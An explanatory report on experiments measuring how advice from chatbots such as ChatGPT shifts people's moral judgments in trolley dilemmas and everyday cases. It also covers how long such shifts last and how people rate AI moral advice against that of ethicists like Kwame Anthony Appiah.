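# How advice from language models shifts people's moral judgments, and how long the shifts last

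## What a shift in moral judgment is and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models (systems trained to produce text) that people can talk with. About half of US adults now use one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). They mostly look things up and get work done, but some also ask moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a lie to a parent was excusable. Since December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, researchers have been running experiments to test whether people change their minds when a chatbot tells them what is right, and whether the change lasts.

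### How many people ask

Nobody has a good count of how many people seek moral advice from chatbots. In the Washington Post article *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, the psychologist David DeSteno (2026) wrote that millions now do. He was drawing on surveys led by Helen Zheng and Liane Young and reported in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Their paper is about who asks more often (religious people do), and it doesn't give a simple percentage of people who ask. Some 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, so "millions" is a safe guess.

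A May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), found that 27% of US adults who use the internet turn to chatbots for emotional or social purposes. Of those users, 53% agreed that they turn to AI when they need advice on how to handle difficult situations with other people. This means that roughly 14% of US adult internet users, or one in seven, turn to AI for such advice. The true share is probably higher, because the other 73% were not asked this question and some of them must seek such advice too.

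Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's language model, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they themselves should do. Anthropic sorted these requests into nine topics. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the requests, and ethics was one of the five topics that shared the rest, so questions plainly about ethics were a small fraction of all conversations. But many moral questions fall under other topics. "Should I forgive my brother?", for example, is a moral question that was presumably counted under relationships.

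People ask language models for moral advice, though many say they have little trust in AI on ethical matters. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens in the spring and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Surveys cannot show whether this distrust keeps people from being swayed. Conversation records cannot either, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have to give people advice and test whether their judgments change.

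### The trolley cases

Many of the experiments use a sacrificial dilemma, an imagined case in which harming one person would save several others. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. In the switch version, someone can turn the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge over the track, which will kill him.

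In both versions one person dies to save five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) note in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*. Utilitarians judge acts by their total results, so they tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases. Followers of Immanuel Kant object to using a person as a mere means, and pushing the man off the bridge does this because his body stops the trolley. The Kantian verdict on the switch is less clear, because the person on the other track is not used as a means. The five would be just as safe if that track were empty.

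Psychologists have borrowed these terms to describe ordinary people. A utilitarian inclination is a tendency to judge acts by their total results. A deontological inclination is a tendency to reject harmful acts whatever their results. Most people have some of each, so a chatbot can argue either side of the trolley cases without saying anything absurd, which makes the cases useful for studying advice.

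The cases also have a drawback. Hardly anyone will ever stand on that bridge, and changing one's answer has no consequences. Someone who changes their answer to the trolley problem after reading a paragraph of text might not change their mind about whether to lend money to a sister.

### Do reasons come before the judgment or after it?

A person may read a chatbot's argument for pushing the stranger and then say that pushing is right. Whether the argument convinced them depends on how moral reasoning works, and psychologists have long disagreed about that.

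Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2001 paper, *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, that a moral judgment usually begins as a quick intuition and that the reasoning comes later to defend it. The standard illustration is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception, and suffer no harm. People tend to say at once that this was wrong. When they mention inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the siblings used contraception and were not harmed. Many run out of reasons but keep the judgment. Reaching a judgment first and finding reasons for it afterwards is called post hoc rationalization.

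On the rival view, people can revise their moral judgments by reasoning. Most moral philosophers think of their own work this way, and in psychology the view goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development as growth in the ability to reason. A person who approves of the switch and condemns the push might look for a difference between the two, find none that seems to matter, and therefore change one of the verdicts. Genuine revision is a change in judgment made because of reasons the person has considered.

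Haidt's 2001 account gives a large role to other people, who can change our moral judgments by getting us to see a case in a new light, or simply by letting us know what they think. Haidt also allowed that private reasoning sometimes overrides an intuition, though rarely. Both accounts therefore predict that advice will change people's judgments, so finding that it does is not in itself evidence against Haidt.

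The two explanations differ on how much the reasons matter. If people change their judgments because of the reasons, advice with a good argument should move them further than the same advice with a bad argument or none. If they change their judgments for some other cause, removing the argument should make little difference. Krügel and colleagues later ran that comparison with the bridge case. Another test is to ask people about a new case to which the same argument applies. They should apply the argument's principle there if they accepted it, but not if they only adopted the verdict on the first case.

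### Compliance and internalization

A person whose stated judgment shifts may not have changed their mind. Social psychologists, following work by Herbert Kelman in the 1950s, distinguish compliance, which is going along with advice outwardly, from internalization, which is adopting the view as one's own. An employee who praises the boss's plan in a meeting but complains about it at home has complied, while one who defends the plan at home has probably internalized it.

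Compliance can affect the results of an experiment with a chatbot, even though nobody needs to stay on good terms with one. Participants know that researchers will read their answers, and they can often guess what the study is about. Some will give the answer they think the researchers want.

Researchers can make it harder for participants to guess which answer is wanted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to restate the participant's reasons before adding a new perspective, and never to say in which direction it was guiding them. An attentive participant may still work out the direction from the questions. Asking again later, without the chatbot, also helps, because compliance should fade once there is nobody to comply with. It is less clear whether a shift that lasts must be a genuine revision of the participant's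 judgment.

Outside the laboratory, internalization is difficult to tell apart from outward agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes users who kept asking whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable. They answered the chatbot's verdicts with phrases such as "you're right" and often adopted its moral language as their own standard. This looks like internalization, but people also type "you're right" to end a conversation, and the transcripts don't show how the users behaved afterward.

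### Measuring a shift

In this report, a shift is the difference that advice causes in a person's moral judgment. Comparing people who consult chatbots with people who do not cannot isolate a shift, because the two groups already differ in other ways. For example, Zheng and colleagues found in two studies that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many kinds of sources accounted for much of that link. If chatbot users had stricter views on adultery, religion could explain the difference even if the chatbots had no effect.

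Researchers randomly assign participants to receive different advice, so that people who are religious, stubborn or eager to please are spread across the groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups' judgments then differ by more than chance would produce, the advice is the likely cause.

The measured effect of advice depends on what the comparison group receives. The cleanest choice is a group that receives no moral advice, perhaps one that chats about something irrelevant for the same length of time. Some experiments instead give opposite advice to two groups, as Krügel and colleagues did. Suppose 60% of the people told to sacrifice the one person approve of doing so, compared with 20% of the people told not to. The gap of 40 percentage points shows that the advice matters, but we can't tell from it how many people would have approved without advice. If 20% would have approved anyway,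 only the advice in favour had an effect. If 40% would have approved, each kind of advice shifted approval by 20 points.

Many studies also take ratings before and after the advice, say from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely right). This makes small effects easier to detect, because each person serves as their own baseline. It does not remove the need for a comparison group. People who answer a question twice may drift simply because they have thought about it for longer. The usual calculation therefore subtracts one change from another:

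shift = (after − before, with advice) − (after − before, without advice)

If the advised group rises by 12 points and the comparison group by 2, the shift is 10 points. But asking participants beforehand can lead them to guess the purpose of the study, and some people will stick to their first answer to look consistent.

Ten points on one scale cannot be set beside half a point on another, so researchers often convert shifts into a common unit. Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, expresses the size of a difference in standard deviations:

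d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers usually pool it from both groups. If it is 25 points, a shift of 10 points gives d = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average advised person would then be above about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect. Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels are rules of thumb and don't show whether an effect matters.

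A reader comparing studies should check what each one divided by to get d. The same 10 points give d = 0.67 if people mostly agree to begin with and the standard deviation is only 15. Some before-and-after studies divide by the spread of the changes rather than the spread of the ratings. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, that choice alone raises d from 0.4 to about 0.63 for the same shift.

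### Retention and durability

Durability is how much of a shift is still there when researchers ask again days, weeks or months later. A simple way to express it is retention:

retention = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

In an invented example, two groups rate an act at 50 on average before any advice. Right after talking to a chatbot, the advised group is at 60 and the comparison group is still at 50, so the immediate shift is 10 points. A month later, the advised group is at 58 and the comparison group is at 52, so the shift is now 6 points and retention is 6/10, or 60%. The comparison group has to be measured again at the follow-up because the advised group's ratings alone would suggest that 8 of the 10 points remained, or 80%.

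Retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it is less certain than it looks. If the 6 points at follow-up have a margin of error of plus or minus 4, retention could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, even if we treat the original 10 points as exact. Retention also doesn't measure the size of the remaining shift. If a shift of 1 point persists in full, retention is 100%, even though the shift is very small. The 60% is also an average over the group. Everyone may have kept 60% of their change, or six people in ten may have kept all of it while the other four returned to their original judgments.

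A rating taken minutes after the advice cannot show how long a shift lasts, however large the shift is. Two experiments might both find a shift of 10 points after five minutes, even if the effect is gone by the next morning in one and intact a year later in the other. The first few minutes may also be unrepresentative, because the chatbot's wording is still fresh in participants' minds, no friend has had the chance to disagree, and participants are still in the study that supplied the advice. The 2023 trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues took each participant about five minutes, so it can show that advice influenced an answer but not whether participants still held that view later in the day.

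Some participants don't return for the follow-up, and if those the chatbot annoyed are the most likely to drop out, the shift will look more durable than it was. Those who do return may remember the number they gave last time and repeat it.

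## ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, the published version of *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT several differently worded versions of the same question, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They did this on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opened a new conversation each time. ChatGPT gave arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers thought these arguments were well phrased but not very deep. They kept three answers on each side and, a week later, showed them to people as moral advice.

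### The first experiment

The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents from an online panel and paid each of them $1.25. Each person read either the switch case or the bridge case with a screenshot of one of the six answers, then judged whether sacrificing the one person was right. About half were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". The others read the same answers, attributed to "a moral advisor" and with every reference to ChatGPT removed. The researchers assigned people at random to 24 conditions, which combined two cases, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

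At the end, participants had to say who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who got both questions right, as they had announced in advance.

The advice reversed the majority judgment in the bridge case. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 25% when it advised against it. With the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. All four figures are from the researchers' follow-up paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025).

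The advice also moved judgments in the switch case, where Krügel and colleagues report a z of 3.76 for ChatGPT and 3.74 for the moral advisor. The z statistic is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance. In the bridge case, z was 5.37 for ChatGPT and 9.94 for the moral advisor. In Jørgensen's interview *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (2023), Ostermaier confirmed that ChatGPT's influence was larger in the bridge case.

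The researchers concluded that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew that a chatbot was advising them. That probably understates the difference in the bridge case, where the gap was 38 points with ChatGPT and 55 with the moral advisor. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but in the follow-up the gaps were similar, at 43 and 57 points. A difference of this size in the same direction twice is unlikely to be chance. Naming ChatGPT as the source probably weakened the advice somewhat, though it left most of the effect in place.

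Each participant also saw only one answer and was not told that ChatGPT had given the opposite answer to a reworded question. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the study does not report how well participants understood how ChatGPT produces its answers. The experiment shows that people follow a chatbot's advice even when they know it comes from a chatbot, but they might be more careful if they had just seen the chatbot contradict itself.

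### Did participants notice the influence?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. The researchers used these replies to work out a hypothetical judgment without advice for each person. For example, they counted someone who approved of pushing as still approving if that person said the advice had made no difference, and as disapproving if the person said they would have judged differently.

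Because the advice was assigned at random, people advised for and against the sacrifice should have started with similar views. If they could discount the advice accurately, their judgments of what they would have thought without it would match. But in both cases, and with both sources, people who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. The gap became reliably smaller only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge case. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people adopted ChatGPT's random stance as their own and underestimated its influence.

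The 80% figure alone does not establish this. If ChatGPT's advice never pushed anyone the opposite way, a gap of 38 points means that it changed the verdict of 19% of people on average, so the 20% who said they would have judged differently are about as many as we should expect. But if those 20% had been the people who followed the advice, switching their answers would have closed the gap. The gap remained, so many of them had gone against the advice and still said that it had changed their verdict. Some may have been rebelling against ChatGPT. Others were probably answering carelessly, in which case the question is a rather poor measure of self-knowledge.

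Participants had less confidence in the other participants than in themselves. Only 67% thought that the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Taking the arguments away

People might follow a chatbot's advice because it comes with arguments. In May 2023 the same researchers tested this idea with the bridge case. They used two of ChatGPT's earlier answers, one for the sacrifice and one against, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Half of the participants read the whole answer, and the other half read only the advice. The researchers again named either ChatGPT or a moral advisor as the source, which made eight conditions. They again analysed only the participants who could identify both the advisor and the advice, 1,269 people in total.

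The table gives the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The researchers detected no added effect from the arguments. Both gaps were slightly larger without them, though this could be due to chance. The study's size is only a minor concern, because a large effect would have shown up. A rough calculation from the reported group sizes, averaged over the two sources, suggests that the arguments changed the gap by between −16 and +3 points.

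### The case for rationalization

Participants also rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the advisor, both on a scale from 0 to 6. They found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 versus 3.29), and they gave ChatGPT less authority than the moral advisor (2.28 versus 2.91). But advice with an argument did not sway more people, and the moral advisor did not sway significantly more people than ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues therefore doubt that plausibility or authority explains the advice's influence.

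Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those advised by ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31 and those advised by the moral advisor rated it at 3.79, although both groups had read the same text. Followers rated the moral advisor higher on authority, at 3.19 compared with 2.79 for ChatGPT. The researchers infer mainly from these ratings that people first took the advice, because it got them out of a painful choice, and then looked for a way to justify doing so. On this account, followers of the moral advisor could appeal to the advisor's authority, but ChatGPT had little, so its followers told themselves that the advice made sense. This would be post hoc rationalization much as Haidt described it, except that the verdict came from an advisor rather than the person's own intuition.

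The ratings don't show whether this ingenious reading is correct. The researchers considered whether people might instead have followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, but thought this unlikely because randomization should have made the groups alike. Randomization did make everyone advised by ChatGPT comparable with everyone advised by the moral advisor, but not the followers in each group, because people chose whether to follow the advice. A person who distrusts chatbots may follow one only when its advice seems especially sensible, which would raise the followers' average rating without any rationalization.

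When the advice included an argument, ChatGPT's average plausibility rating was 0.52 higher than the moral advisor's among people who followed the advice, but only 0.19 higher among all participants. People who rejected ChatGPT's advice must therefore have found it less plausible than people who rejected the moral advisor's. We would expect this if people used plausibility to decide whether to listen to a chatbot, but also if those who rejected the advice marked it down afterwards to justify themselves. Participants rated plausibility after giving their verdicts, so we can't tell from the ratings which happened.

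People may also have expected less of ChatGPT, which would make a decent paragraph from it more impressive. In 2023, many people would have been surprised that a chatbot could discuss ethics at all.

The comparison of authority has a problem too, because both advisors scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale. An unnamed "moral advisor" evidently had little authority, so we can't infer from the similar results that a respected priest or a close friend would have no more influence than ChatGPT.

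*Justification optional* (2026), the journal version of the follow-up, is more cautious in its conclusion. Its abstract says that advice "might" offer people an easy way out of a moral dilemma, where the earlier version said that it seems to.

### Other ways to explain the result

The sentences the researchers deleted may not have told participants anything new. Anyone who reads the bridge case can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man in front of a trolley kills him. A bare recommendation to push could draw attention to the first fact, and one not to push could draw attention to the second. If so, people might still have changed their verdicts because of reasons they supplied themselves. A fairer test of whether arguments matter would use an argument that most participants had not thought of.

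The result might also be limited to dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Someone torn between two options has little to lose by following whoever speaks first, and Ostermaier told Jørgensen of a hunch that uncertain people are easier to sway. Giving some weight to another opinion is not obviously irrational when one's own is close to fifty-fifty. Philosophers call this deference, which means treating an advisor's recommendation as a reason to believe what is recommended, and a person can do this without rationalizing.

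Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested more ordinary problems. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. In their third study, 663 participants in the UK gave an initial judgment on a 100-point scale, asked a chatbot about other problems, and then saw its advice on the dilemma. The advice always favoured the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons for it. Another got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the text about as long as the first group's. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

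Judgments in the first two groups combined moved about 8 points towards the selfish option, with no significant difference between sensible reasons and none. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the other direction, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

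The study supports the main finding of the trolley follow-up, with before-and-after ratings and far fewer exclusions, but it leaves more room for reasons to matter. If the two groups were about the same size, the averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without. The uncertainty is wide enough that reasons could have added nothing or roughly doubled the effect. People also took advice without reasons on who should get a used laptop, which is hardly a tragic choice. This makes one part of the rationalization explanation less likely, since relief from distress can't be the only reason people take such advice.

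Participants may have followed the advice to please the researchers. This would explain why neither the arguments nor the source made much difference, since participants could have taken any advice as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The absurd advice counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because participants who only wanted to please could have followed that too. But they could also have guessed that the researchers expected them to reject it.

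Answers to the question about judging without advice are somewhat better evidence against deliberate compliance. Participants who had gone along with ChatGPT only for show could have given their real opinion there, but few seem to have done so. Landes and colleagues found something similar. Their participants largely reported that the chatbot had not affected their answer, about equally often after sensible reasons, no reasons and absurd ones, even though the absurd reasons had moved them the opposite way. People may still have wanted to look consistent or independent. But if they were only being polite to the researchers, many of them were unwilling to admit it or did not know it.

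Earlier work by the trolley researchers also suggests that people pay little attention to who is advising them. The talk slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarize three experiments in which about 1,600 participants had to choose between loyalty to a friend and duty. One group was told that their advice came from an algorithm that based it on convicted criminals, and this advice influenced them about as much as an impartial human advisor's did. Similarly, in the second study by Landes and colleagues, a chatbot that had given useless advice in the preceding minutes was as persuasive as a helpful one when both gave the same moral advice. Together with the laptop result, this suggests that people reject moral advice that is obvious nonsense but hardly consider how reliable its source is.

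These findings concern questions of value. Arguments can matter a great deal when the question is mainly factual. In the dialogues about conspiracy theories discussed later in this report, facts accounted for most of the persuasion.

### The people who were left out

The biggest weakness of the 2022 experiment is that its analysis excludes 59% of the participants based on their answers to questions asked after the advice.

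The exclusions make the average effect look larger than it was. Many of those who failed had presumably paid little attention to the screenshot, so the advice can't have done much to them. If it did nothing to them at all, and if people failed at the same rate in every condition, the effect of ChatGPT's advice on everyone in the bridge case was

0.41 × 38 + 0.59 × 0 ≈ 16 percentage points

For the moral advisor, the same calculation reduces the effect from 55 points to about 23. The effect on attentive people is relevant because someone who asks a chatbot for advice will usually read the answer. But the 38-point figure doesn't measure the effect of showing the advice to a cross-section of people.

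A worse problem is that the 16 points may be too high as well, because whether people passed could have depended on whether they agreed with the advice. Someone who skimmed the screenshot and then had to say what it recommended might well guess that it recommended whatever they had just chosen. People who happened to agree with the advice would then pass more often than people who disagreed, and the analysis would count their agreement as influence.

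An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the advice had no effect, and 40% of people approved of pushing whichever advice they read. Suppose also that 60% of those whose verdict matched the advice passed the questions, compared with 25% of the rest. Out of 100 people advised to push, 24 who approved and 15 who disapproved would remain, so approval would be 62%. Out of 100 advised not to push, 10 who approved and 36 who disapproved would remain, so approval would be 22%. Even though the advice changed nobody's mind, there would be a 40-point gap in approval and about 43% of people would pass, very close to the real results.

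I don't think—

and the other studies bear this out—that the filter produced the whole gap. Landes and colleagues removed only 25 people from their third study and still found that advice moved judgments. The 2023 follow-up is less help here. It reproduced the bridge percentages closely, but it used the same kind of filter, so it would have reproduced any bias as well. Comparing all 1,851 original participants by the advice they received, whatever they remembered of it, would avoid the problem.

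### No group without advice, and no second measurement

Everyone in both trolley experiments received advice, so the gaps between the groups can't show which advice changed people's judgments. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger before they get any advice, which suggests that the advice to push swayed more people than the advice not to.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the design in Japan and added a group of 111 people who got no advice. In this group, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5% in the bridge case. Another 1,814 people got advice on one of four problems, including the two trolley cases. The advice shifted judgments in the switch case but had no detectable effect in the bridge case, the opposite of what one would expect from the American results.

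Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little to counter the strong feelings that pushing someone arouses, perhaps especially in Japan. Ikeda also didn't use a memory test to exclude people, as the American study did, which may have made the effects smaller. With roughly 113 people in each group, Ikeda could have missed a gap of 10 points, but would almost certainly have found a gap of 38. The group without advice is a flawed comparison because Ikeda surveyed it a few weeks earlier, gave it several problems at once, and did not assign people to it at random. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the 38-point gap applies to people and chatbots in general.

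Other studies that asked people for a verdict both before and after advice also found that it influenced them, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study with military cadets, found that the median judgment rose from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after an advisor recommended minimizing deaths. A robot moved the cadets about as much as a human did. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that people often abandoned their first decision when advice opposed it, particularly if they had begun with a utilitarian verdict in a sacrificial dilemma. AI and human advice again had similar effects.

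Neither trolley experiment had a follow-up, so we don't know how long the shifts last. Landes and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the shifts in their own studies would be fairly short-lived, because people seemed to respond to the recommendation rather than the substance of the issue. If they are right, the effect of a bare "push him" might fade faster than the effect of an argument, even though both work equally well at first, and an experiment that stops after five minutes would miss the difference.

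### Is moral advice from chatbots still inconsistent?

The researchers wrote in their follow-up that ChatGPT had come to recognize the trolley problem reliably and no longer advised either way. But whether it gives advice depends on how one asks. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put both cases to two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, and told them to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. They sent each question 1,000 times with the same wording.

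| Model and case | Yes, sacrifice one | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, bridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, bridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Two people who asked GPT-4o this question about the switch had about a one in four chance of getting opposite advice. For o1-mini on the bridge dilemma, the chance was about one in six. Each model was more consistent on the other dilemma. GPT-4o never advised pushing the stranger, and o1-mini almost always advised pulling the lever.

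Models' answers also vary with the wording of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, covered in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, found that models' moral choices depended on whether the question was worded so that a given choice meant answering yes or no. People did not show this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

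Refusals don't always last, either. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ethical dilemmas to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. When a model occasionally replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers asked it to choose one of the options. Users can press for a verdict in the same way.

Krügel and colleagues objected to ChatGPT's inconsistency because it meant that people were adopting a random opinion. But a consistent chatbot would not necessarily be better. When a chatbot recommends the sacrifice to half of its users and advises the other half against it, the shifts partly cancel out across the population. A chatbot that recommends it 99% of the time, as o1-mini did in the switch case, moves nearly all users in the same direction, and its next version may move them in another. Pfeffer and colleagues tested only one wording of each dilemma, and they warn that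 any such test applies only to the version tested, because a model's moral stance can change markedly with each release.

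## Ratings of AI moral explanations against those of ethicists

Krügel and colleagues measured whether people followed a chatbot's moral advice. Other researchers have asked people to rate such advice, usually alongside advice from a human. These ratings measure perceived moral expertise, which is how moral, trustworthy and thoughtful readers find the advice, regardless of its actual quality. Language models have scored well since 2023, even against a professional ethicist.

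Several of these studies build on the Moral Turing Test, which the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. They adapted it from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge reads answers to moral questions from a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a human, so the philosophers also proposed a comparative version. In that version, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

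### GPT-4o against *The Ethicist*

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a weekly column in the New York Times magazine. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model.

In a first study, before the comparison with ethicists, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by ordinary Americans and by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The participants found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often. The differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

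In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than Appiah's for being morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Dillion and colleagues found no significant difference only for nuance.

The researchers didn't tell participants that a language model had written some of the texts. In both studies, many participants correctly identified the AI's writing when asked to guess. GPT-4o therefore didn't pass the original test, though it passed the comparative one.

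The paper's preprint was titled *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. In the more modest journal title, the model only "rivals" the ethicist, and the expertise is "perceived". This wording fits the data better, because the study did not measure whether anyone's advice was right.

People have also rated a language model's advice above that of columnists other than Appiah. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

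### GPT-4 against philosophy students

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions, with a limit of 600 characters per answer, and kept its first answer to each.

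The researchers then had 286 US adults compare the ten pairs of answers on ten qualities. Only seven participants guessed, before anyone mentioned AI, that some of the answers were not written by humans. On average, participants picked GPT-4's answer as more intelligent in three more pairs than they picked the student's. The margin was about two pairs for agreement and rationality, and between one and two for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. The researchers found no reliable difference in how compassionate, emotional or biased the answers seemed.

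Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64). This statistic reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4. Most leaned only slightly, with a median margin of 1.4 pairs out of ten.

The researchers next told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right about 71% of the time, and 80% of them got more than half of the pairs right. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. They suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their high quality. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues.

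Some pairs of answers offered little moral substance to compare. In the robbery pair, both answers condemn the robber. The student calls the victim "a hard-working person", a detail that isn't in the scenario, while GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Someone who prefers GPT-4's answer is judging that it better explains a verdict almost everyone already shares. Doing well in that comparison is much easier for a language model than doing well on a dilemma about which thoughtful people disagree.

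The human answers used for comparison were also weak. The students, like the ordinary Americans in the first study by Dillion and colleagues, wrote only a few sentences for a study, and even their best answers were below the standard expected of an ethicist. The comparisons with Appiah are therefore more informative.

### The Wharton study

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, also compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's. They used 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, including one about a man who had spent 15 years hiding from his spouse a trust fund that paid $25,000 a month. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style sample and adjusted their instructions until its answers had a similar format. The median length was 323 words for GPT-4 and 322 for Appiah.

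Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. No raters were told who had written which piece.

| Raters | Appiah's average rating | GPT-4's average rating | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
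| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The usefulness ratings were practically tied in all three groups. Only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference when they had to choose.

The result for the experts is weaker than it looks, because the 110 choices came from only 11 people and the usefulness ratings from six. The later journal version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), reports a confidence interval for the experts' choices that, converted into percentages, runs from about 34% to 75% in favour of GPT-4. The panel could therefore have come from a population of experts who prefer Appiah two to one. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless write that human experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, which such a small panel can't establish.

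The study does have one clear advantage over that of Dillion and colleagues. All 20 dilemmas were published after the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, so that data can't have included Appiah's answers. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training period overlapped at least partly with the columns that Dillion and colleagues used. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the answers its own were compared with. That would help a model produce answers as good as Appiah's, though it is less clear how it would help a model produce better ones.

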